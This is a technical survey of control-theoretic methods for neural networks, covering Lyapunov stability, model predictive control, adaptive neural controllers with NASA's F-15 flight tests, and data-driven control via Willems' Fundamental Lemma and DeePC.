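# Control engineering applied to neural networks: predictive control, data-driven control and neural controllers

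## Feedback, stability and what counts as a guarantee

Control engineering makes physical systems behave as intended by measuring them and adjusting their inputs, as thermostats and aircraft autopilots do. Over more than a century, the field has developed methods for proving, before a machine runs, that it will settle where its designers want and stay within its limits. Neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters that a computer fits to data, came with no such proofs. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to supply them, usually by applying one control method to one kind of network. These attempts rest on a few ideas, most of which can be shown in an example with a single number.

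### A loop with one number in it

Engineers call the system under control the *plant*. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve; for a pendulum these are the angle and the speed. Take a plant whose state is one number x, which changes at each time step k according to

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

where u is the input. With no input the state grows by a fifth at every step, and a start at 1 leads to about 6.2 after ten steps. A *controller* is a rule that computes the input from the state (machine learning researchers usually call it a *policy*). The rule u(k) = −0.5x(k) turns the equation into x(k+1) = 0.7x(k), and now ten steps shrink the state from 1 to less than 0.03.

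The plant and controller form a *closed loop*, in which each one's output affects the other's next input. Stability is a property of the whole loop, not of either part alone. For example, if the plant's coefficient is 1.6 instead of 1.2, the same rule gives x(k+1) = 1.1x(k), which grows without limit.

An *equilibrium* is a state that the loop never leaves by itself, here x = 0. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the usual definitions of stability. An equilibrium is *stable* if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a state that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for all time. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough to it converges to it. Convergence alone would be too weak, because a state could start near the equilibrium and move far away before returning.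 *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese) describes a system in the plane where almost every trajectory converges to the same point on a circle, but a trajectory that starts just to one side of that point travels all the way round the circle first.

Stability is also different from safety. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) illustrates the difference with an oven. Converging to 200°F is a stability property, while never exceeding 400°F is a safety property. An oven that passes 450°F before settling at 200°F is therefore stable but unsafe. In the current formal definition, used in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), a loop is safe if no trajectory from a specified set of permitted starting states ever enters a specified set of unsafe states.

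### Lyapunov's argument

The 0.7 loop has an explicit solution, but most nonlinear systems have no formula for the state at step k. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without such a formula. His method is to choose a function V that measures how far the system is from rest, much as energy does, and show that V falls at every step. For the 0.7 loop, V(x) = x² works. After one step its value is (0.7x)² = 0.49x², so it has fallen by 0.51x², which is positive unless x is already zero.

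For a general loop x(k+1) = f(x(k)) with its equilibrium at zero, the conditions on some region D around zero are these:

- V is continuous, V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D.
- V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0 throughout D. This proves stability.
- V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 throughout D except at zero. This proves asymptotic stability.

The proof starts with a level c low enough that the states near zero with V(x) ≤ c form a closed region inside D. Since V cannot rise, a trajectory that starts in this region stays there, and a smaller c keeps it as close to zero as required. To extend asymptotic stability to every starting state, the strict conditions must hold everywhere and V must grow without bound far from the equilibrium.

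The theorem gives no method for finding V, and the obvious candidate may not be enough. Dahleh and colleagues try the total energy of a pendulum with friction. The energy never increases, but its rate of change is zero whenever the pendulum momentarily stops, so the strict condition fails even though the pendulum does come to rest. They prove the stronger result with a second, less natural function.

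Linear systems are the exception, because there is a recipe for finding their Lyapunov functions, and much of textbook control relies on it. If x(k+1) = Ax(k) for a matrix A, the loop is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A (roughly, a factor by which A stretches one of its characteristic directions) is below one in absolute value. Then one can choose any positive definite matrix Q, solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, and use V(x) = xᵀPx as a Lyapunov function. In the example, A is 0.7, and choosing Q = 0.51 gives P = 1, so V(x) is x² again.

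### How far a guarantee reaches

Real motors and valves have limits. Suppose the input in the example cannot exceed 1 in either direction. The rule −0.5x still works while x lies between −2 and 2, but outside that range the input stays at its limit. From x = 4 the next state is 3.8, so the loop recovers slowly. From x = 5 the state stays at 5, and from x = 6 it moves to 6.2 and keeps growing. The *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium, is therefore everything strictly between −5 and 5. No other controller with the same limit could enlarge it, because at 5 or beyond, in either direction, even the full input cannot bring the state closer to zero.

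The standard shortcut of replacing a nonlinear system with its linear approximation at the equilibrium does not reveal this, because the approximation at zero is 0.7x whatever the limit on the input. Bof and colleagues prove that a stable approximation implies a stable nonlinear system, but only in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be small.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. If V is a Lyapunov function, every set V(x) ≤ c on which the Lyapunov conditions hold is invariant. In the example, every interval from −b to b with b below 5 is invariant. Engineers usually can't compute the exact region of attraction, so they compute a set of this kind and report it as an inner estimate. If an invariant set contains no unsafe states, the loop is also safe from every starting state in the set.

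*Robustness* means that a property survives disturbances and errors in the model. With an unknown push w of size at most 0.3 at each step, the example becomes x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + w(k). The state no longer settles at zero, but the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Any bound d on the push gives an invariant interval of half-width d/(1 − 0.7), as long as the input stays off its limit. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives a similar theorem for controllers designed on a learned, simplified model. If V shrinks by a factor ρ per step in the model, and the mismatch between model and plant adds at most e to it, then the set where V ≤ c is invariant for every c from e/(1 − ρ) up to the level where the assumptions stop holding. The example also tolerates some error in the plant's coefficient. The rule −0.5x stabilises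 any plant whose true coefficient lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so a designer who assumed 1.2 could have underestimated it by anything less than 0.3.

### Model predictive control

The rule −0.5x is fixed in advance. *Model predictive control* (MPC) computes each input afresh by planning. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the idea to 1963 and its first industrial success to the chemical plants of the 1970s, whose processes were slow enough for the computers of the time. The basic algorithm is a loop of four steps:

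1. Measure the current state.
2. Using a model of the plant, find the sequence of the next N inputs that minimises a total cost while respecting all limits on inputs and states. N is the *horizon*.
3. Apply the first input of the plan and discard the rest.
4. At the next time step, return to 1.

Predictive control is a form of feedback because it measures the system repeatedly. A major advantage is that the planning problem can include limits directly, which a fixed formula such as −0.5x cannot.

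An optimal plan does not guarantee a stable loop. The example plant shows this if the input limit is ignored and each step of the plan has a cost of x² + 10u², which penalises input heavily. With N = 1, the input affects only states after the plan has ended, so the optimal choice is u = 0 and the state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, as it would without a controller. With N = 2 the factor is about 1.09, which is still unstable. With N = 3 it is 0.97, and with a very long horizon it approaches 0.71. The short plans fail because their cost does not include what happens after the last step. A short horizon can even destabilise a stable plant. In one textbook case with two state variables, the state of a plant that settles by itself grows by a factor of about 1.31 per step under five-step plans.

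*An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control* (Berberich and Allgöwer, 2024) lists two remedies: a sufficiently long horizon or a condition on the end of the plan. The simplest end condition requires every plan to finish exactly at the equilibrium. Suppose the controller has found such a plan and applied its first input. At the next step it can drop the used step from the old plan and append one step of resting at the equilibrium, which adds zero cost. This patched plan respects all the limits, and its cost is lower than the old plan's by the cost of the step just taken. The new optimal plan has at most the same cost as the patched plan. The optimal cost therefore falls at every step until the state reaches the equilibrium, so the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function. The same patching shows that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later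 one does too, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

Requiring the plan to end at the equilibrium shrinks the region of attraction, because the method then works only from states that can reach the equilibrium within the horizon. With the input limit of 1 restored, three-step plans exist only for starting states up to about 2.1 from zero and ten-step plans up to about 4.2, while the physical limit is 5. Grüne describes a less restrictive alternative, in which the plan may end anywhere in a chosen set, provided that from each state in the set some input keeps the plant inside it and lowers an added end cost by at least the running cost of that step. As the word "nominal" in his title indicates, the whole argument assumes that the mismatch between model and plant is small enough to neglect.

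### What is difficult about a neural network

Each layer of a standard feedforward network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and passes the results to the next layer. The final layer is linear, so it omits the nonlinear function. The most common nonlinear function is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

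The controller with the input limit is already such a network. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses the identity sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, where sat cuts a number off at ±1. Two ReLU units can therefore reproduce the limited version of −0.5x, which has three straight pieces. In a larger network, each unit is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination that occurs has its own linear formula. The eigenvalue recipe applies only to the piece around the equilibrium, and it does not apply at all if the equilibrium lies on a boundary between pieces. No textbook formula describes where a trajectory ends up if it starts further out and crosses from piece to piece.

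Exact questions about the outputs of a ReLU network are NP-complete even without a plant, as Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Practical methods therefore compute bounds that overestimate the possible outputs. In a closed loop, the overestimate at one step becomes part of the input at the next, so the error compounds. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard for a loop containing a single neuron.

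Korda showed that, when the size of the loop is unrestricted, no algorithm can correctly decide for every linear plant with a ReLU controller whether the loop is asymptotically stable from all starting states. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that the corresponding safety question, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states, is also undecidable, even with a trivial plant and a single starting state.

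*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) proves the same for predictive control of a linear plant, even with a one-step horizon and the simplest possible cost functions. Both this proof and Korda's reproduce, inside the loop, a linear system with cut-offs whose stability was already known to be undecidable. The undecidability comes from piecewise linear feedback rather than from learning, and conventional controllers with limits have it too. Designers of predictive controllers can use the end condition to get stability by construction, but a network trained only to perform well has no built-in equivalent.

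Undecidability rules out a universal test for stability, but it is still possible to prove that a particular loop is stable. Korda gives a method that does this by searching for a Lyapunov function, and it succeeds on examples with up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons. A failed search does not settle whether the loop is stable. Researchers also try to prove less than global stability. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026), for instance, seeks a Lyapunov function only on a bounded region around the equilibrium.

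### Three ways to use control engineering on a network

In the first, the network is the controller. It replaces −0.5x, and the task is to prove a property of the loop it forms with the plant. The proof needs a model of the plant as well as the network's weights. The hardness results above for loops that contain a network apply to this setting.

In the second, a conventional method guards a learned policy. A safety filter, for example, leaves the network's proposed action unchanged if it is provably safe and otherwise alters it as little as possible. The network can be arbitrarily large and opaque because the proof concerns the guard. A cruder guard switches to a traditional controller when the system crosses a safety threshold. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, consider such thresholds more widely transferable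 than the other methods but point out that they limit what the AI system can do.

In the third, engineers analyse the network itself as a system with inputs and outputs, whether or not it controls anything. They may measure how sharply its output can respond to a small change in input (the Lipschitz constant), or treat a network with internal memory as a dynamic system. Ullrich and colleagues want to go furthest in this direction, arguing that control theory assumes explicit equations, which learned systems lack, so notions such as stability need new definitions before they can apply to those systems.

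Much research on safe learning fits none of the three because it proves nothing about the result. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) separates methods that formally certify a learned policy from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that only encourages safety. Data-driven control, which computes a controller directly from recorded measurements, needs no neural network. It matters here because the first two uses depend on a good model of the plant, and often nobody has one.

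### Four kinds of support

Papers in this field use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength. A theorem, such as the stability result for predictive control, covers every system that satisfies its assumptions. Mathematics alone cannot show whether a particular plant satisfies those assumptions.

A computer-checked certificate applies to one trained network and one model of the system it controls, including any model error the analysis allowed for. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) prove a theorem giving conditions for stability, then use a numerical solver to find a Lyapunov function that meets them for a given network. For a network trained to balance an inverted pendulum, the result is an ellipsoid of starting states from which the modelled pendulum returns upright, so the certificate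 covers infinitely many trajectories. A retrained network needs a new certificate.

Simulation runs the model from a finite number of starting states, so it can disprove a claim of stability with one failed run but can never prove it. *Structure and Optimization of Parameters for Neural Network Controllers* (2023) notes that testing shows "the presence, not the absence, of errors". In the example loop, a thousand simulations from starting states between −4 and 4 would all succeed, even though the loop fails beyond 5.

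Of the four, only a hardware test involves the real plant, with its friction, delays and sensor noise. It can expose errors in a model that a theorem, a certificate and a simulation may all rely on. El Mabsout describes how policies trained in simulation can fail on real machines because the simulated dynamics differ from the real ones. But hardware runs are slow and expensive, so few are done, and they rarely reach the dangerous states where a guarantee would matter most. The most convincing case for a neural controller on a physical machine combines a certificate that explicitly allows for model error with measurements on the machine indicating that the true error stays within that allowance.

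## Neural networks as controllers, 1989 to 2010: first stability proofs and flight tests

Engineers first put neural networks into control loops to handle plants whose equations they could not write down. For linear plants with unknown coefficients, they could already use *adaptive control*, which adjusts a controller's parameters while it runs. By 1980 several groups had proved that suitable adjustment rules keep the whole loop stable, but those proofs relied on linearity, and almost nothing comparable existed for nonlinear plants. Attempts to use networks for control go back to the 1960s, as Everett notes, but the idea became much more attractive in the late 1980s, when mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer of enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as required. Engineers could then treat an unknown nonlinear plant as a network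 with unknown weights.

### Identification first, then control

Narendra and Parthasarathy proposed using neural networks in adaptive controllers in *Adaptive identification and control of dynamical systems using neural networks* (1989), and published a full account in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks* (1990). Backpropagation, the standard training method, requires knowing how each weight affects the error, but in a control loop the controller's weights affect the error through the plant, which is unknown. Narendra and Parthasarathy solved this by training one network to imitate the plant (*identification*) and then using it in place of the plant when adjusting the controller.

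In one of their simulations, the plant's next output is f(y(k), y(k−1)) + u(k), where y is the output, u the input and f an unknown function. A network N first learns f from 100,000 steps of random inputs. The controller then applies

u(k) = −N(y(k), y(k−1)) + 0.6y(k) + 0.2y(k−1) + r(k),

where r is a command signal. If N equals f, the two cancel and the plant follows a simple linear model that the designer has chosen. This worked well in simulation when identification came first. It also worked when learning and control started together and the weights changed at every step. When the weights changed only every ten steps, the output grew without bound.

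Two other simulations showed that a system can track its target well and still have problems. In one, the output error went to zero, but the estimates of two plant coefficients settled at 4.71 and 3.59 instead of the true values of 1 and 0.8. In the other, the output also followed its target, but the input grew without limit. That plant responded to u(k) + 1.1u(k−1), so an input that alternates in sign and grows by 10% at each step cancels out and does not affect the output. Narendra and Parthasarathy had only simulations, and they called for adjustment rules with a proof of stability.

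### The proof on one neuron

The argument that answered this call fits a plant with one state and a network with one neuron. The plant, now in continuous time, is

dx/dt = wφ(x) + u,

where φ is a known continuous function and w is an unknown constant. The controller uses its current estimate ŵ to cancel the unknown term, and adds ordinary feedback with a gain k > 0:

u = −kx − ŵφ(x).

Writing w̃ for the weight error w − ŵ, the closed loop is dx/dt = −kx + w̃φ(x). It remains to choose how ŵ should change. Take the Lyapunov function V = x²/2 + w̃²/(2γ), which counts both the state and the weight error, with γ > 0 setting the speed of learning. Since w is constant, w̃ changes at the rate −dŵ/dt, and so

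dV/dt = −kx² + w̃(xφ(x) − (1/γ)dŵ/dt).

The designer does not know w̃ and cannot control the sign of the second term, but can make its bracket zero by choosing

dŵ/dt = γxφ(x).

This leaves dV/dt = −kx². The learning rule is therefore derived from the stability proof, although it is also a form of backpropagation driven by the control error.

Since V never rises, x and ŵ stay bounded. The strict Lyapunov condition fails because dV/dt is zero whenever x is zero, whatever the weight error. But V cannot fall below zero, so the total of kx² over all time is finite. Because x also cannot change arbitrarily fast, Barbalat's lemma shows that x tends to zero, though ŵ need not approach w.

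One case can be solved exactly, with φ(x) = x, w = 3 and k = γ = 1, starting from x = 1 and ŵ = 0. The feedback alone is too weak, so the state grows to about 2.24 before the estimated weight ŵ is large enough to drive it to zero. The estimate ends at about 4.24 instead of 3 because learning stops once x has vanished, whether or not the estimate is right.

### Approximation error and drifting weights

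No finite network matches a real plant exactly. Let e be an error of size at most ē added to the plant's equation, covering both the mismatch and any outside disturbance. The same calculation now gives

dV/dt = −kx² + xe,

which is certain to be negative only where |x| > ē/k. The controller keeps driving x back towards a band of half-width ē/k, and a higher gain narrows the band. Inside the band V can rise, and since x is small there, the rise can only go into the weights.

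In the example, a constant error of 1 makes ŵ grow without limit, roughly as the cube root of time. It reaches about 16.5 after 1,000 time units and about 146 after a million. Meanwhile, x creeps towards zero, so someone watching only x would not notice a problem. But the loop's effective feedback gain grows with ŵ, and a real motor with delays and limits cannot follow ever sharper commands. Lewis (1995), in *Neural-Net Robot Controller*, warned that standard backpropagation can produce unbounded weights when it runs inside a control loop.

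Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek (1999), in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, prove that the weights stay bounded if the neurons' outputs are *persistently exciting*. For one neuron, this means that the average of φ(x)² over every time window of some fixed length stays above a positive minimum. Designers can't count on this condition, since good control often holds the state still and removes the variation. Adaptive control had already produced several repairs that do without it:

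- A leak pulls the weight towards zero. In *e-modification* the pull is proportional to the control error, so that dŵ/dt = γ(xφ(x) − κ|x|ŵ) with a small κ > 0. In *σ-modification* the leak does not depend on the error.
- A *dead zone* stops learning while the error is small. Van Doornik, Ben-Menahem and Ishihara (2011), in *Control of robots using radial basis function neural networks with dead-zone*, use one to dispense with persistent excitation for robot arms.
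- *Projection* keeps the weights inside a range fixed in advance.

With e-modification and a known bound W on |w|, V falls whenever |x| exceeds (ē + κW²/4)/k or the weight error exceeds W/2 + √(W²/4 + ē/κ). In the drifting example with W = 3 and κ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.2 for the state and 5 for the weight error. The loop settles at x ≈ 0.43 and ŵ ≈ 4.3, so the leak stops the drift but leaves a lasting error in x. A smaller κ lowers the threshold for the state but raises the one for the weight error.

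### From one neuron to a robot arm

For a robot arm, Lewis and colleagues replace x with a vector that combines the joints' position and speed errors, and w with a matrix of weights. The cancellation in the proof still works because of a known property of the equations of rigid arms. All weights can start at zero. Only the feedback term is then active, and this is a conventional robot controller that keeps the arm stable while the network learns. Earlier neural schemes often needed starting weights that already stabilised the plant, and such weights are very hard to find.

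The network approximates the arm's dynamics only on a bounded region, so the proof must also show that the arm stays there. This requires a small enough initial error and a high enough feedback gain, so the guarantee is local and depends largely on the conventional feedback.

Training two layers is harder because the first layer's weights sit inside the nonlinear functions, so the cancellation fails. Lewis and colleagues replace each function with its linear approximation at the current weights and treat the remainder as another disturbance, which they bound and counter with an extra control term. They point out that assuming the remainder is zero would mean assuming the unknown function is linear. Training the first layer is useful because networks with fixed first-layer functions need many more functions as the number of inputs grows. The lower bound they quote for the approximation error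 shrinks only as 1/L^(2/n), for L functions of n inputs. With the ten inputs of a two-joint arm, halving that bound takes 32 times as many functions.

They simulated a two-joint arm with links one metre long. Conventional feedback alone kept the errors bounded. Adding a network with fixed first-layer functions and the plain learning rule improved the tracking but produced large weights. E-modification gave much better tracking with smaller weights. No theorem gave the required number of hidden neurons, so they found by trial that ten were enough for their two-layer controller. A designer also cannot easily check the theorem's other inputs, which include bounds on the ideal weights and on the approximation error.

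### Fixed networks as bounded nonlinearities

In parallel, other researchers analysed networks whose weights were fixed after training. Narendra and Parthasarathy had represented neural control loops as linear dynamic blocks connected to networks. In the 1990s Kazuo Tanaka in Japan, and Johan Suykens, Joos Vandewalle and Bart De Moor in Belgium, derived stability tests from this representation by replacing each neuron's exact function with bounds on it.

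The loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.5tanh(x(k)), where tanh is a smooth function that levels off at ±1, is asymptotically stable from every starting state. For every nonzero x, tanh(x) equals s·x for some s between 0 and 1. The next state is therefore (0.9 − 0.5s)x, and the factor multiplying x always lies between 0.4 and 0.9, so the state shrinks toward zero at every step. The proof uses only the bounds on s and no other property of tanh.

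If the plant's coefficient is 1.2, as in the earlier example, the factor ranges from 0.7 to 1.2 and the argument does not hold for all x. The loop itself is also not stable from every starting state, just as under the input limit. The argument still holds for |x| < 2.46, where s stays above 0.4 and the factor stays below one.

With n neurons there are n such multipliers, and setting each to its smallest or largest value gives up to 2ⁿ linear systems with matrices A₁, A₂ and so on. Tanaka used *linear differential inclusions* to seek a single positive definite matrix P such that AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P is negative definite for every one of them. Then V(x) = xᵀPx decreases for every mixture of these systems, and the real loop is always such a mixture. Finding P is a convex optimisation problem, for which reliable solvers became available in the same decade. Suykens and colleagues covered loops in which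 linear maps and bounded nonlinearities alternate several times, and also imposed their stability conditions as constraints during training.

These tests are sufficient but not necessary for stability. A stable loop can fail them because they allow the multipliers to vary freely from step to step, including in combinations that the network never produces. The number of corner systems also doubles with each added neuron. The quadratic constraints that researchers have applied to larger networks since 2019 developed from this approach.

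### NASA's F-15 flights

The best-documented test of an adaptive network on a full-size aircraft in this period was NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a heavily modified F-15 from 2006. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe its design in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. A conventional controller computed the surface movements needed to make the aircraft respond like a reference model with good handling. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections when the aircraft's response differed from the model's. The networks reacted only to these errors and received no information about what had failed.

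The learning rule had the same form as e-modification, and the computer applied it 80 times a second. The engineers added a dead zone set at 120 percent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres and limited the size of the weights. A separate flight-critical computer enforced limits and monitored safety, an early example of a backup arrangement. The networks were very simple. To make them easier to analyse, the team had removed the products between inputs, so each output was essentially a weighted sum. The flights therefore tested the adaptation law much more than the networks' ability to represent complicated functions.

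One simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and a strong roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. With no failure, both gave fine tracking a 2. Their ratings with the failure were as follows:

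| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° from trim | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

In pilot A's flight with the −2° failure, the network made the pitch response quicker and cut the unwanted roll by about 30 percent near the frequency that mattered most. Pilot A remarked on both changes. But in two of the three cases, pilot B ran into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustain each other.

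Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command. This weight reduced an unwanted coupling between the two axes but distorted the roll response. In their linear model, increasing a second weight, in the roll network, restored the normal response. That second weight had not changed in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The dead zone protects the weights from drift, but here it also prevented the network from correcting the fault. A narrower dead zone would have let the network adapt, but with more risk of learning from noise.

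The pilots also adapted. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 with practice, and during the task the pilot unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to compensate for the failure, which changed the signals the networks learned from. The robot-arm proof assumes that the desired motion is given in advance, but here the pilot was also learning and reacting to the networks.

The other simulated failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that, without adaptation, the gain of the pitch control loop could have fallen by 46 percent before stability was lost at a mild setting, and by only 7 percent at the most severe. Adaptation, which the team had flown up to the second most severe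 setting, improved these margins, but only indirectly, because the learning rule reduced tracking error without measuring the margin. The weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

In a summary of the programme, Bosworth reports that the weights generally moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm learning. The safety monitors disengaged the system only after very aggressive pilot inputs. The aircraft was also more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted, so the simulated failure was milder than the engineers intended.

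### The assurance problem

Safety engineers at the University of York were meanwhile working out what a certifier would need. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly found "a complete absence of analytical certification methods" for networks. As a result, according to *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007), industry typically confined networks to advisory roles, and the main international standard for safety-related electronics allowed them in safety-critical systems only at its lowest integrity level.

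They argue that evidence about the development process, such as documentation and team management, is weak, and that a safety case needs evidence about what the network itself computes. Low measured error does not supply this. Ensembles of differently trained networks had reached very low error rates, but engineers could still analyse each member only as a black box. Their paper sets four criteria for a network in a critical role:

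1. It maps inputs to outputs safely, with known hazards removed or controlled.
2. Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs.
4. It does not produce hazardous outputs.

The Lyapunov proofs partly meet the second and fourth criteria, since they bound the control error and the weights. But in the F-15 flights, the weights stayed within their limits throughout pilot B's oscillations, so bounded weights did not ensure acceptable handling. The same frozen stabilator also led to different weights and a different roll response depending on who was flying.

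Kurd, Kelly and Austin also identify a conflict with normal software practice, which starts from a complete specification, whereas engineers turn to a learning system when they cannot write one. They propose a hybrid network. Experts write down the rules they know and insert them into the network, training refines them, and engineers extract the revised rules and check them for hazards. In service, the network may adjust its rules only within bounds that engineers approved in the hazard analysis. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied the idea to jet engines, and *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) worked it out for one type of network. The approach depends on people being able to read the extracted rules, which becomes impractical as networks grow.

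Several obstacles kept adaptive networks out of routine certified use. The stability theorems assume bounds that nobody can measure beforehand. Conventional stability margins apply to controllers with fixed parameters, so NASA's analysts had to fix the weights at their values from the end of a task before they could explain the oscillation. The benefit was also too modest to do much to justify the cost of certification. With the frozen stabilator, pilots who had some practice managed about as well without the network.

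Showing that neural controllers are safe remained a problem after this period. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, wrote that experts still considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe, largely because nobody could show how a network reaches its conclusions. Much of the later research on guarantees avoids having the network learn during operation.

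## Data-driven control from 2005: steering an unknown system from recorded data

To control an unknown plant, Narendra and Parthasarathy first trained a network to imitate it. Since 2005, other researchers have computed the control inputs directly from a recording of the plant's past inputs and outputs, without first fitting equations or a network to the data. Most of this work is on physical plants such as tanks, drones and power converters, and does not analyse neural networks. However, guarantees for learned controllers require a plant model, and a recording can sometimes take its place.

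### The Fundamental Lemma

This research builds on a theorem by Jan Willems, Paolo Rapisarda, Ivan Markovsky and Bart De Moor, which control engineers call the *Fundamental Lemma*. It applies to linear plants that follow the same rule at all times. Linearity means that adding two possible behaviours, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another possible behaviour. Any stretch cut from a long recording is also a possible behaviour, because the rule doesn't change over time. An engineer can therefore cut one recording into overlapping windows and add multiples of them to produce new behaviours. The lemma gives a condition under which this produces every possible behaviour of the plant.

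A *Hankel matrix* holds the windows as its columns. For a recording u(0), …, u(N−1) and windows of L steps, it is

```
         | u(0)    u(1)   ...  u(N−L)   |
H_L(u) = | u(1)    u(2)   ...  u(N−L+1) |
         |  ...     ...   ...    ...    |
         | u(L−1)  u(L)   ...  u(N−1)   |
```

The inputs are *persistently exciting of order L* if no row of this matrix is a combination of the other rows. Now take a linear plant with n state variables whose inputs can steer the state anywhere, and record it under inputs that are persistently exciting of order L + n. The lemma states that two L-step sequences ū and ȳ are a possible behaviour of the plant exactly when some vector of weights g satisfies

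H_L(u)g = ū and H_L(y)g = ȳ.

With m inputs, the recording must have at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 steps.

Suppose a plant follows the rule y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + u(k), but the engineer does not know the rule and has only this recording:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(k) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y(k) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |

The plant has one state variable, so two-step windows need inputs that are persistently exciting of order 3 and at least five steps of data. The recording just suffices. The three-step windows of the input are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which form a matrix with independent rows. The two-step matrices are

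```
H₂(u) = | 0     0      1       0      |
        | 0     1      0       0      |

H₂(y) = | 1     0.5    0.25    1.125  |
        | 0.5   0.25   1.125   0.5625 |
```

The output is now 2, and the engineer wants to predict the effect of an input of −1. Only the third column has a nonzero first input, so it gets the weight −1. That column then contributes −0.25 to the current output, and a weight of 2.25 on the first column brings the total to 2. Applying the same weights to the bottom row gives the next output, 2.25 × 0.5 − 1.125 = 0. This matches the hidden rule, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Other weights would also fit, such as 2 on the fourth column in place of 2.25 on the first, but the lemma guarantees that they all give the same prediction. If every recorded input had been zero, no weights could have produced an input of −1, and the engineer could not have predicted its effect from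 the recording.

Persistent excitation in this form is a yes-or-no condition. It would still hold if the single pulse in the recording were 0.01 instead of 1, although sensor noise of similar size would hide the pulse's effect. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures excitation by the size of the matrix H_L(u)H_L(u)ᵀ. In the example, with L = 3, this matrix is the identity for a pulse of 1 and one ten-thousandth of the identity for a pulse of 0.01. The proof also gives a lower bound on how informative the resulting data are. The bound is larger in directions in which the inputs can easily push the state, so the data tend to be least informative about the parts of a plant that are hardest to influence.

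### Planning with a recording

Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018), in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, put these matrices in place of the model in predictive control. Their algorithm, DeePC, works as follows:

1. Before operation, record the plant and build Hankel matrices whose windows cover a short past and a future of N steps.
2. At each time step, take the most recent measured inputs and outputs. Admit only weights g for which the past rows of the matrices reproduce these measurements.
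3. Among these weights, find those whose future rows have the lowest cost while respecting the limits on inputs and outputs.
4. Apply the first input of this plan, then return to step 2.

DeePC matches the recent past instead of measuring the state. If the past window is long enough, only one state is compatible with it, so the weights determine the plant's starting state without anyone having to compute it. For a linear plant with noise-free data, Coulson and colleagues prove that DeePC chooses the same inputs as ordinary predictive control with a perfect model. Short plans can therefore make the loop unstable in DeePC too.

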